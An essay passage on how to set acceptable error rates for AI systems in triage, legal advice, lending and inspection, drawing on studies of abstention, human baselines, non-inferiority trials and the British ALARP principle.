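Most tests of language models don't account for any of this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that they give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so answering improves the expected score only above 90% confidence. Ideally the penalty would match the real harm, but the paper calls this impractical because the harm varies with the application and its users. The operator of a tenants' advice service at least knows who its users are, and may soon be able to set *t* itself, since *Reinforcement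 Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports training a single model to follow different stated targets, though its example is competition mathematics.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both errors on a legal task. Models had to say which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a point of law) a judge was citing a case for, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, which returns a probability for each option, did so in 30%. But Jev also abstained on 26% of the items that included the right holding, compared with fewer than 8% for the text-generating models.

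Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Compared with the most cautious text-generating model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong picks when no holding was right and at least 660 more needless abstentions. On those two counts alone, Jev is better only if a wrong citation is more than about five times as bad. This comparison leaves out the items where a model chose a wrong holding although the right one was on the list. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is in legal research, and tries ratios of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

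Members of the public often leave out important facts, so a system advising them should abstain or ask a question fairly often. *LexPilot* (2026) gave three models consultations on Chinese civil cases with essential details missing. The models pointed out the gap in only 4% to 7% of cases and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34% to 41%. A separate check can help. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), models usually calculated a tax bill even when the facts contradicted each other. When the same model also had to look for contradictions, it abstained on 70% to 83% of such cases, and its accuracy on sound cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

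### Asking people for the exchange rate

Researchers have tried to measure directly how many false alarms people would accept to detect one more case, mostly in cancer screening. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues asked patients and health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel cancer scan and analysed the answers of 122 people. The enhanced version found one more cancer in every 5,000 people, and the researchers kept raising its number of false alarms to see when each person would switch back to the standard scan. The median professional accepted 1,250 false alarms for the extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median professional accepted 6 and the median patient 22.

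The researchers had told patients that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy and that about 1 colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations. Some patients may well have thought that finding one cancer justified that many perforations, but probably few of them calculated the number.

Answers also depend heavily on the question. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian task force, describes a survey of 479 American women in which 80% would accept 100 false alarms per life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a choice experiment with 1,018 European women, over 60% of whom would accept a 20% false-alarm rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about 7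 false alarms per cancer detected. That figure is a minimum, because the women who accepted 7 might also have accepted 500.

Doctors can want limits on missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals that no available method can meet together. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about patients whose chest pain might come from a heart attack or a related emergency. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% of the GPs would accept a missed-diagnosis rate between 0.1% and 1%. Three quarters would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals per case. Harskamp and colleagues conclude that clinical judgement cannot meet both targets, since getting below 1% would mean referring virtually everyone, while 25 to 50 referrals per case would leave a missed rate of 1% to 5%. They add that science cannot determine which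 ratio is acceptable and that people outside medicine should join the discussion.

The patients' figures may not be the right ones, even though patients suffer the missed cancers. Someone imagining their own cancer may not think about the people who would wait longer because of thousands of needless scans. A missed case can also harm people who were not surveyed. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* cites the statistician Jerzy Neyman's example of X-ray screening for tuberculosis, where a person wrongly cleared is likely to infect others.

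### Harms that resist a common scale

A quarter of the participants in the bowel-scan study would not trade one kind of error for the other at any of the rates offered. Some may have misjudged the harms, since about a third of those who at first refused to trade on cancer changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed those harms. Others may have thought that a missed cancer and a wasted hospital visit can't be measured on the same scale, and many people would say the same of a family's eviction and a lender's lost interest. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* raises the more practical difficulty that in most medical decisions the gains and losses are unknown and impossible to measure.

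*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) starts from the decision instead. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never put a number on either. The formula turns any cut-off into such a ratio. Refusing to accept any missed cases amounts to a cut-off of zero. In the invented service, that would send all 1,000 callers to hospital, where the 50 with emergencies would queue among 950 others.

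This reply seems right but incomplete, because an implied ratio is not evidence of what anyone believes. A hospital short of beds might raise its cut-off to 10% without thinking that a missed emergency is only nine times as bad as a needless trip. Its patients would get the same treatment as if it did, which is a good reason to publish the ratio and let them object.

People may not need to agree on an exact ratio either. Vickers and colleagues tested a model for choosing biopsies on the records of 740 men. At cut-offs between about 10% and 90%, it did better than giving everyone a biopsy or giving nobody one. They estimate that most men's cut-offs lie between 10% and 40%, so two men who disagree about the ratio could still agree to use the model. In the invented triage service, the original cut-off is better for anyone who would accept fewer than about 63 needless trips to avoid one missed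 emergency. Someone who says 20 and someone who says 50 would both keep it, and would disagree about the setting only with someone who says 200.

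## Using human performance as the limit

A human baseline is the measured failure rate of people doing the same task. It is appealing because people who disagree about how many needless trips are worth accepting to prevent one missed emergency may still agree that a triage tool should do no worse than the nurses it replaces. Using this baseline also keeps the service's existing balance between missed cases and false alarms, and nobody has to justify a new number. But someone still has to decide which people to compare the system with, how to count their errors, and how much worse than them the system may be.

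### Choosing the comparator

Suppose the best nurse in a telephone service misses 3% of emergencies, the average nurse misses 8%, the nurse on duty at 4 a.m. misses 12%, and callers who judge for themselves miss 25%. A tool that misses 9% is worse than the best and average nurses, but better than the night nurse and much better than callers judging for themselves. The relevant figure is 8% if the tool will take calls that the average nurse now answers, and 25% if it will cover hours when nobody answers the phone.

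Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, applied this reasoning to symptom checkers, the online questionnaires that advise people where to seek care. They judged the checkers of the time inferior to seeing a doctor but probably better than searching the web, and recommended them only for people who had not yet contacted a health service. Some of the researchers worked for digital health companies, which had an interest in the easier comparison with web searches, but that comparison was also the right one for people who would otherwise have searched the web.

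Another option is to compare people who use the system with people who don't. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz argues that the right benchmark is whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers without it, not how the AI performs alone. This is the right test for a law firm whose lawyers check the output. A tenant who asks a chatbot directly has no lawyer to check the answer, so the fair test compares tenants using the chatbot with tenants using whatever they would have used otherwise.

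### How often nurses and call handlers get it wrong

The same nurses can provide very different baselines, depending on which errors are counted. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the urgency that staff assigned on arrival with the treatment each patient turned out to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. Staff under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%, but they missed 34% of critically ill patients. A supplier whose tool missed 20% of critically ill patients could call it much safer than the nurses, while a critic who compared that 20% with the 3.3% could call it six times worse. The study's standard is also hard on the nurses, because meeting it would require them to know on arrival what treatment each patient would need.

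Telephone services raise the question of which staff's performance should set the limit. In England, NHS 111 callers first speak to a call handler without clinical training, who follows a software script. A clinician, usually a nurse, then calls about half of them back and assesses them again with different software. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 calls that had gone through both steps to hospital records. Emergency departments later rated 3,003 of these callers as needing immediate or very urgent care. The clinicians had told 493 of them (16.4%) that they could wait longer than six hours. By the same measure, the call handlers had under-triaged 159 (5.3%).

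The handlers achieved this by being cautious. Of the callers they rated as needing care within two hours, 21% went to an emergency department within a day, against 46% of those the clinicians rated that way. A new tool could therefore fall between the two groups, missing fewer cases than the clinicians but more than the handlers, and raising fewer false alarms than the handlers but more than the clinicians. "No worse than people" is a sufficient standard only if the tool does at least as well as one group on both errors. Otherwise the service must still decide how many extra false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. The 16.4% may also be too low, because it leaves out callers who followed a clinician's wrong advice to wait and did not reach hospital that day.

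Even after Sexton and colleagues adjusted for the type of call, the odds of a clinician under-triaging a patient who was later admitted were about 16 times as high at the top of the middle 95% of clinicians as at the bottom. A tool that matched the average would be clearly better for some callers and clearly worse for others, depending on which clinician would otherwise have answered.

Basing the limit on the performance of more highly trained staff does not guarantee a stricter limit. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* describes a Danish comparison in which a panel of 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls. The panel found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls taken by general practitioners and 6.1% of calls taken by other physicians, but in only 3.7% of calls taken by nurses using decision software. The nurses also over-triaged more.

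How researchers test people affects the measured error rate as much as it does for chatbots. On written scenarios, 69 Swiss nurses under-triaged 27% of cases, according to *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres*, researchers posed as patients and phoned 17 centres, where staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. The paper notes that the invented patients had problems of low or moderate urgency, which staff handle less well than obvious emergencies. Comparing a system's result on one set of cases with a published human rate from another is close to meaningless. Both have to be tested on the same cases and against the same reference standard.

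### Lawyers, law students and loan officers

The Vals AI test of legal research tools gave lawyers and AI products the same questions. According to LLRX, the lawyers were 69% accurate, at least nine points behind the AI products. A limit set at the lawyers' error rate would allow wrong answers to 31% of questions, which few clients would knowingly accept.

Schwarcz's own evidence comes from the randomised trial with 127 law students already mentioned, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). Each student completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, the tool that retrieves legal sources (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools improved overall quality in four of the six tasks, but the evidence on accuracy was mixed (LawNext, *Another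 New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025).

The researchers found 4 hallucinations in work done without AI, 3 in work done with Vincent and 11 in work done with o1-preview. vLex, which makes Vincent, advertised in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool hallucinated less than the students. With about 254 assignments in each condition, the difference between 3 and 4 is no evidence of that. The gap between 4 and 11 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the 15 hallucinations were equally likely to fall in either condition. The trial is better evidence about quality and speed than about rare errors, and it tested models from 2024.

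*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports an earlier trial in which GPT-4 produced only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. When it did help, the least skilled participants benefited most. A supplier that tests its product with weak practitioners will therefore tend to report a larger benefit than an experienced lawyer would get.

A failure rate for loan officers is much harder to state because, as with a model, the lender can't see which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. A lender can still compare officers with a model. Suppose it divides 20,000 applications between them at random and lends on the same terms in both halves. The officers approve 7,000 of their 10,000 applicants, the model approves 7,500 of its 10,000, and 350 borrowers in each group default. So 7,150 of the model's borrowers repay, compared with 6,650 of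 the officers'.

The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would have repaid, so the model must have wrongly refused about 500 fewer of them than the loan officers did. The lender can work this out without knowing how many either one wrongly refused. "No worse than the loan officers" is therefore easier to check than a fixed limit on wrongful refusals, which requires an estimate of the total. The officers may still be a poor standard, because their decisions may be biased.

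### Current systems against clinicians

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors who discuss a case. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis about 83% of the time. Doctors who could look things up were right about 36% of the time, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

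The gap is large, but it would be odd to use these doctors' performance as the limit, since that would tolerate a 64% failure rate. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the doctors were generalists working under simulated conditions. In practice, a generalist would send many such patients to a specialist. Naming a rare disease is also a different task from deciding who needs to go to hospital tonight. Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system at an American medical centre, which should give a more useful comparison.

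Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved triaging accuracy*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of an emergency department that introduced an AI triage tool. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. This supports using the tool with a nurse, but the study gives no failure rate for the tool working alone, so it does not justify replacing nurses with it.

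### Testing whether a system is no worse

Because no trial can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, researchers test whether the system is worse by less than a stated amount, the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the service has set the margin at 2 percentage points, and in a trial the nurses miss 8% of emergencies and the system misses 9%. The observed difference is 1 point, but the true difference could be larger, so the system passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below 2 points.

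With *n* emergencies in each arm of the trial, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.08 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.91) / *n*]

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 1 point.

| Emergencies in each arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 points | −1.4 to 3.4 points | Fails |
| 10,000 | 0.39 points | 0.2 to 1.8 points | Passes |

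The smaller trial leaves too much uncertainty to tell whether the system is too dangerous. At the same observed rates, the system would pass with about 6,000 emergencies in each arm. In the invented telephone service, a trial with 10,000 emergencies in each arm would need about 400,000 calls.

In the larger trial, the system passes the non-inferiority test even though the whole interval lies above zero, which shows that the system is worse than the nurses. In a service that handles 20,000 emergencies a year, one extra percentage point means 1,800 missed cases instead of 1,600. It is misleading to call a system "non-inferior" when it misses 200 more emergencies a year, and the interval is compatible with as many as 350 more.

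This can still be a reasonable decision if patients get something in return, such as waiting one minute instead of forty for someone to answer their call. The margin is how much worse the service will let the system perform in exchange for that benefit. Whoever sets it should state it in missed emergencies as well as percentage points before seeing the results. If the next system only has to come within 2 points of this one, the losses can accumulate. False alarms need their own margin, because a system could meet the limit on missed emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

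A trial needs far fewer emergencies if the nurses and the system assess the same callers. Suppose both miss the same 6% of emergencies, the nurses miss another 2% that the system catches, and the system misses another 3% that the nurses catch. Only the 5% on which they differ affects the comparison, so about 1,900 emergencies would be enough for the system to pass, instead of 12,000 split between two separate groups. On real calls, only one of them can decide what happens to the patient, so the other has to assess the call without affecting the patient's care.

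### Whether people want a stricter standard for machines

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI tool to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the tool got the first patient wrong. The team was surprised by its own scepticism and realised that it had never decided how many mistakes would be too many. It then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept. On average, 44 staff members would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

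Neither figure closely matches the performance of the people or the tool. In earlier research, human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and the tool disagreed with them on 13%. The tool was about as good as the people, and both would have exceeded the limit that staff set for AI. The survey was also small and informal. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one respondent who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI, and including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

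Australian dermatologists wanted an even higher standard. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 of them, about 16% of those invited. For a tool that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis, 30% wanted an error rate equal to the best dermatologist's and another 22% wanted a lower one. Almost every practising dermatologist would fail to meet that standard. If the tool instead helped non-specialist health workers screen for melanoma, only 38% wanted an error rate equal to or lower than the best dermatologist's. The respondents seem to have considered who would otherwise do the work.

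Interviews suggest why people make the distinction. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography in Sweden*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a hospital already testing AI on screening mammograms. The women found a radiologist's missed cancer easier to accept because "to err is human". Most expected technology in healthcare to work without errors, though a few said neither humans nor machines could be right every time. Many would still accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did.

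People with macular disease, which damages central vision, responded differently when they had to trade one feature against another. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people to rank 13 ways of reading eye scans, which varied in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), waiting time, whether a person or an AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the result. The error rate accounted for 34% of the importance respondents gave the four features, and having a checker for another 34%. Whether a person or an AI read the scan first accounted for 11%, and preferences for each almost cancelled out. Just over half of those who started the survey did not finish it, and many found the ranking difficult.

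These results are compatible, because the macular respondents were shown an error rate and could take it as given, while the Danish staff had to name one for a tool that had just surprised them. Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that fear of unknown errors lowered the rate the staff named for AI. If so, part of the demand for a stricter limit is doubt about whether the tool will perform in practice as it did in tests, and more testing on local patients would address that doubt better than a lower limit.

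### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Two of the Swedish women gave a more specific reason for strictness. They said a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, whereas an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic.

Nurses and an AI system can miss the same number of calls on average. Suppose 100 callers a year describe a heart attack in an unusual way. If each nurse has a 10% chance of missing such a call, the service misses about 10 of them. If an AI system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it miss every such call, it misses either all 100 or none, and the expected number is again 10.

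The difference appears when people try again. If all 10 callers whom the nurses missed ring back and reach another nurse, that nurse will probably catch nine of them. A flawed system gives all 100 callers the same wrong answer the second time, so the expected number of missed callers stays at 10, while for the nurses it falls to 1. Similarly, a loan applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can go to another, but that is little use if both lenders have bought the same model.

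Real systems are not quite this uniform, since a chatbot's answers vary between conversations, but ChatGPT Health came close when it failed 28 of 32 attempts at one asthma case. A single word in the record can also have a consistent effect. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports a UT Southwestern Medical Center study of paired emergency patients. Both patients in each pair had looked equally sick on arrival, but only one later got worse. The researchers asked AI models which patient to see first, then added one stigmatising detail to the record. Across 221,556 tests, the detail pushed some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

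But human errors are less independent than the argument assumes. Nurses in one service share protocols, training and often software. In Sexton and colleagues' data, the odds of under-triage at one English provider were between five and seven times those at another. An error that a tool repeats is also easier to find, and the developer can then correct it everywhere at once, whereas correcting one nurse does not correct the others. The correction may take a while, though. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that regulators usually approve medical AI in a fixed form, so a tool will read the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one.

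The argument from repetition supports setting separate limits for important kinds of case, and giving patients a way to reach a different decision-maker, more than it supports lowering the overall limit. A system could halve its missed-case rate from 8% to 4% and still miss every unusual heart attack. A second opinion from the same model may not help enough. In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the others. In one simulated case, the panel identified scurvy that GPT-5 alone had missed. But a gap in the model's knowledge could still cause all five to miss the same diagnosis.

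### Unfamiliar errors and the problem of blame

Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, complains that triage systems can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". An experienced nurse might hear in her voice that something is wrong. If the system misses her and catches someone the nurse would have missed, the failure rate stays the same, but different people get hurt. Colleagues also know roughly which mistakes to expect from a tired nurse and have habits for catching them, but those habits may not catch a machine's mistakes.

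If a system's errors are more serious than a person's, the service should compare the harm as well as the rates. If they are only different, the person and the system can catch each other's errors. Suppose a nurse misses 8% of emergencies, a system misses 9%, and either can send a caller to hospital. Together they would miss 6% if their errors overlapped as in the paired trial above, but only about 0.7% if their errors were independent. False alarms would rise unless someone reviewed the disagreements. Radiologists at the Swedish hospital did this in a trial with 55,581 women, discussing every scan that either a reader or the AI had flagged. One radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists and recalled fewer women. Unfamiliar errors are therefore a good argument against letting the system work alone, but a weaker argument for a stricter limit when it works with a person.

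The objection about blame is different because it concerns what happens after the harm. A patient can hold a doctor responsible, and several of the Swedish women thought that a radiologist would have to answer for the AI's mistakes as well, since a tool cannot. But a missed cancer does the same damage whoever answers for it. If nobody is liable, the remedy is to make someone liable. Schwarcz takes this approach to automated financial advice. Gelfand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports Schwarcz's view that firms that develop or deploy such systems should meet the highest standard of conduct that applies to human advisers. That standard governs the firms' conduct and doesn't set how often their systems may be wrong. But a supplier that isn't liable for its errors has less reason to reduce them, so a stricter limit on failure rates may be a sensible stopgap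 where the law gives injured people no one to sue.

### What a stricter standard costs

A limit that keeps out a better system also hurts people. Suppose nurses miss 8% of emergencies and a new system misses 6%, but a regulator insists that machines miss no more than 4%. In a service with 20,000 emergencies a year, the nurses would miss 1,600 and the system would miss 1,200. Each year the rule keeps the system out, the service misses 400 more emergencies than it would have with the system, and nobody will record them as a result of the rule.

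Defenders of strictness can reply that demanding 4% makes the supplier improve. For each year sooner that a 4% system arrives, it catches another 400 emergencies compared with the 6% system. The gains would outweigh the losses from a one-year delay if the supplier reached 4% more than a year sooner than it would have with the 6% system already in use. That could happen, but a service could also accept the 6% system now and write a deadline for reaching 4% into the contract.

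The case for access, by contrast, can favour a system that is worse than a professional. A rural clinic with no radiologist on Saturdays may do better with a tool that is slightly less accurate than a radiologist. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that in understaffed departments, AI need not always meet a stricter standard if it performs at a reasonable level and supports the department. The tenant with a hearing on Monday is in a similar position.

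These replies depend on what would happen without the system. A chatbot that misses 9% of emergencies helps people who would otherwise have stayed at home, but it harms those who would have gone straight to hospital and are now wrongly reassured. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did no better with chatbots than with their usual sources, so even the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing needs evidence. The alternative can also change after the system is introduced, if a hospital uses a tool to cover Saturdays and then stops trying to hire a radiologist, or if the remaining staff lose practice.

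Using human performance as the limit also doesn't require a system to improve once it matches people. If nurses miss 8% of emergencies, a system that misses 6% meets the limit, even if asking each caller one more question would reduce its misses to 4% with almost no extra effort.

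## Reducing errors as far as is reasonably practicable

Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a system that already makes fewer errors than people must still be improved if this is easy to do. The duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for the risk, would have to add any triage question that caught more emergencies for almost no extra money or effort. The limit is the failure rate that remains after the duty-holder has taken every measure it cannot justify leaving out.

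### A miner's death and the meaning of "gross"

The test comes from an English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner named Edwards died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed, and the Court of Appeal had to decide what precautions were "reasonably practicable". It told employers to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may omit a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost carries, in a passage quoted in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators.

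The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains the test to its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. HSE considers it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

Most cases fall between these, and HSE has no formula for them. Its nuclear inspectors start from a rule of thumb that a measure to protect workers may cost up to three times its benefit before they consider the cost grossly disproportionate. For measures that protect the public, the limit is twice the benefit when the risk is low and ten times when it is high.

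*ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to reconcile the "reasonably practicable" test, which gives extra weight to safety, with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would stop when costs equal benefits. An economist might object that spending five times what a benefit is worth uses money that could save more people elsewhere, and this objection is serious in a health service with a fixed budget. The best defence of the extra weight is probably that estimates of benefit are uncertain and the people making them usually work for whoever has to pay.

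Inspectors seldom need the arithmetic because they normally compare an employer's precautions with good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions and others. If a technology is too new for good practice to cover it fully, the duty-holder follows whatever good practice does apply and weighs each further measure on its merits. AI triage is mostly in this position.

### Two lines and the space between them

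HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions, so not every decision depends on weighing a risk against what it would take to reduce it. For risks of death, it suggests boundaries between the regions, which the third column below converts into deaths among a million people.

| Region | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | Deaths per million people | What the duty-holder must do |
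|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Over 100 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two lines | 1 to 100 | Reduce the risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Under 1 | Usually nothing new, though any reasonably practicable measure is still due |

HSE treats protection from risks above the upper line as something everyone is owed, so no benefit to other people makes up for them. Below that line, decisions depend largely on costs and benefits.

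HSE calls both figures guidelines and says the upper one rarely decides a case. Most industries stay far below it. In construction, one of the more dangerous, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000, against a limit for workers of 1 in 1,000. A low average risk doesn't always satisfy HSE. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, below even the lower figure, yet HSE took firm enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk.

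### A triage service with a million users

Suppose an AI tool advises a million people a year, each of them once. Suppose 20,000 of them have an emergency, and the tool misses 5% of those emergencies, or 1,000. If 1 in 50 of the missed emergencies ends in a death that prompt care would have prevented, 20 people die. That is 1 user in 50,000, which puts the service in the middle region.

To compare measures, the service needs a value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, the figure for road safety, and double that for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life has a price. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would pay £1 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them. The example assumes £2 million, to allow roughly for rises in prices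 and incomes since 2001.

The service is considering having nurses call back some of the people the tool told to wait, and also having a doctor speak to every caller.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented | Value of the benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse call-back | £4m | 8 | £16m | 0.25 |
| Doctor for every caller | £60m | 3 more | £6m | 10 |

The service must adopt the call-back, which would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. It can't use a tight budget as a reason to refuse, because HSE does not take into account a duty-holder's ability to pay. With the call-back, the tool and the nurses together miss 600 emergencies, or 3%. If deaths fall in proportion to missed emergencies, 12 people die.

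Adding the doctors would cost ten times what it is worth. HSE's nuclear inspectors might accept a factor of 10 for high public risks, but the risk here, 12 deaths in a million, is about an eighth of the upper line, so the service can probably decline. The limit is then 3%. Nobody chose that number in advance, and it would change if doctors became cheaper or a better tool came out. A measure costing £9 million for the same three lives would be harder to refuse. Its cost would be 1.5 times its benefit, which fails the economist's test but is within even HSE's lowest factor.

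Three deaths per million users is a very small effect to base a £60 million decision on. With death rates of 12 and 9 per million, a trial would need about 9 million users on each side for the difference to be statistically significant. The service would have to estimate the deaths prevented from the number of missed emergencies and a guess at how many of them are fatal. If the doctors prevented nine deaths instead of three, the ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3, and the case for refusing would look much weaker. HSE expects duty-holders to vary their assumptions in this way, especially when they argue against a measure.

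The answer also depends on who counts as being at risk. Among the 20,000 callers with emergencies, the original risk of an avoidable death is 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. Counting all users is defensible if nobody knows who will have an emergency, but less so for people who know they have heart disease.

HSE's figure for individual risk is a poor guide to disasters that harm many people together. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns against applying that figure to other kinds of hazard, but a single software failure can also harm many people. An update that made the tool miss every unusual heart attack could kill dozens of people before anyone noticed, even if the average risk over ten years looked modest.

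### When a cheap measure moves the harm

ALARP is simplest to apply when safety only costs money, but in triage, protecting some patients often harms others. Suppose the service skips the call-back and lowers the cut-off, preventing the same eight deaths but sending 100,000 more people to hospital. If crowding causes one death for every 10,000 extra visits, ten people die as a result, two more than the change saves. Yet the change costs the tool's supplier almost nothing, so ALARP would require it if the calculation counted only the supplier's expenses and the callers' safety.

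HSE limits a duty-holder's calculation to risks it can control. A railway operator, for example, need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, though the government may consider this. A software company could similarly argue that it need not count its triage tool's effect on hospital queues. A health service that runs both the triage phone line and the hospital could not make that argument, so it is better placed to do the calculation.

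### Applying the idea to a model's errors

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, show how to do these sums for a machine-learning model. They work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, at HSE and at several universities. They define a model's risk as the expected impact of using it. For a model with a fixed list of possible outputs, the formula is

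R = Σₛ Pr(*s*) × Σₒ Pr(*o* | *s*) × I(*s*, *o*)

Here *s* is the true situation, *o* is what the model reports, and I is the impact of acting on that report in that situation. The formula weights the impact of each combination by its expected frequency and adds up the results. It combines the base rate, the failure rates and the harm from each error, which earlier sections treated separately.

Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. On 246 test images, it missed 9 of 169 defective welds and raised a false alarm on 5 of 77 sound ones. Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways of working. An inspector could examine every image at £350 each, the firm could act on the model alone, or an inspector could check only the images in which the model reported one of the two more serious defects. They assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. The expected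 costs per image, including repairs and failures, were as follows:

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Not fully penetrated | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the choice depends on how common defects are. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

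The model got all 60 of the images in the last row right, but the statistical method used by Di Francesco and colleagues still leaves a chance of about 1 in 64 that the model will pass the next such weld as sound. An unrepaired weld of this kind costs nearly £100,000 on average.

The cheapest option can still fail the test in *Edwards*. If 100 of 1,000 welds have defects, split equally between the three kinds, the inspector costs £500,000 and the hybrid about £391,000. But some £180,000 of the hybrid's total is the expected cost of failures in unrepaired welds. Avoiding those failures would cost the firm roughly £290,000 more in inspections and repairs, or 1.6 times the benefit. Under HSE's rules of thumb that is not grossly disproportionate, so the firm might still have to inspect every weld. Di Francesco and colleagues again use the ordinary break-even point when they say that a model's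 risk is ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

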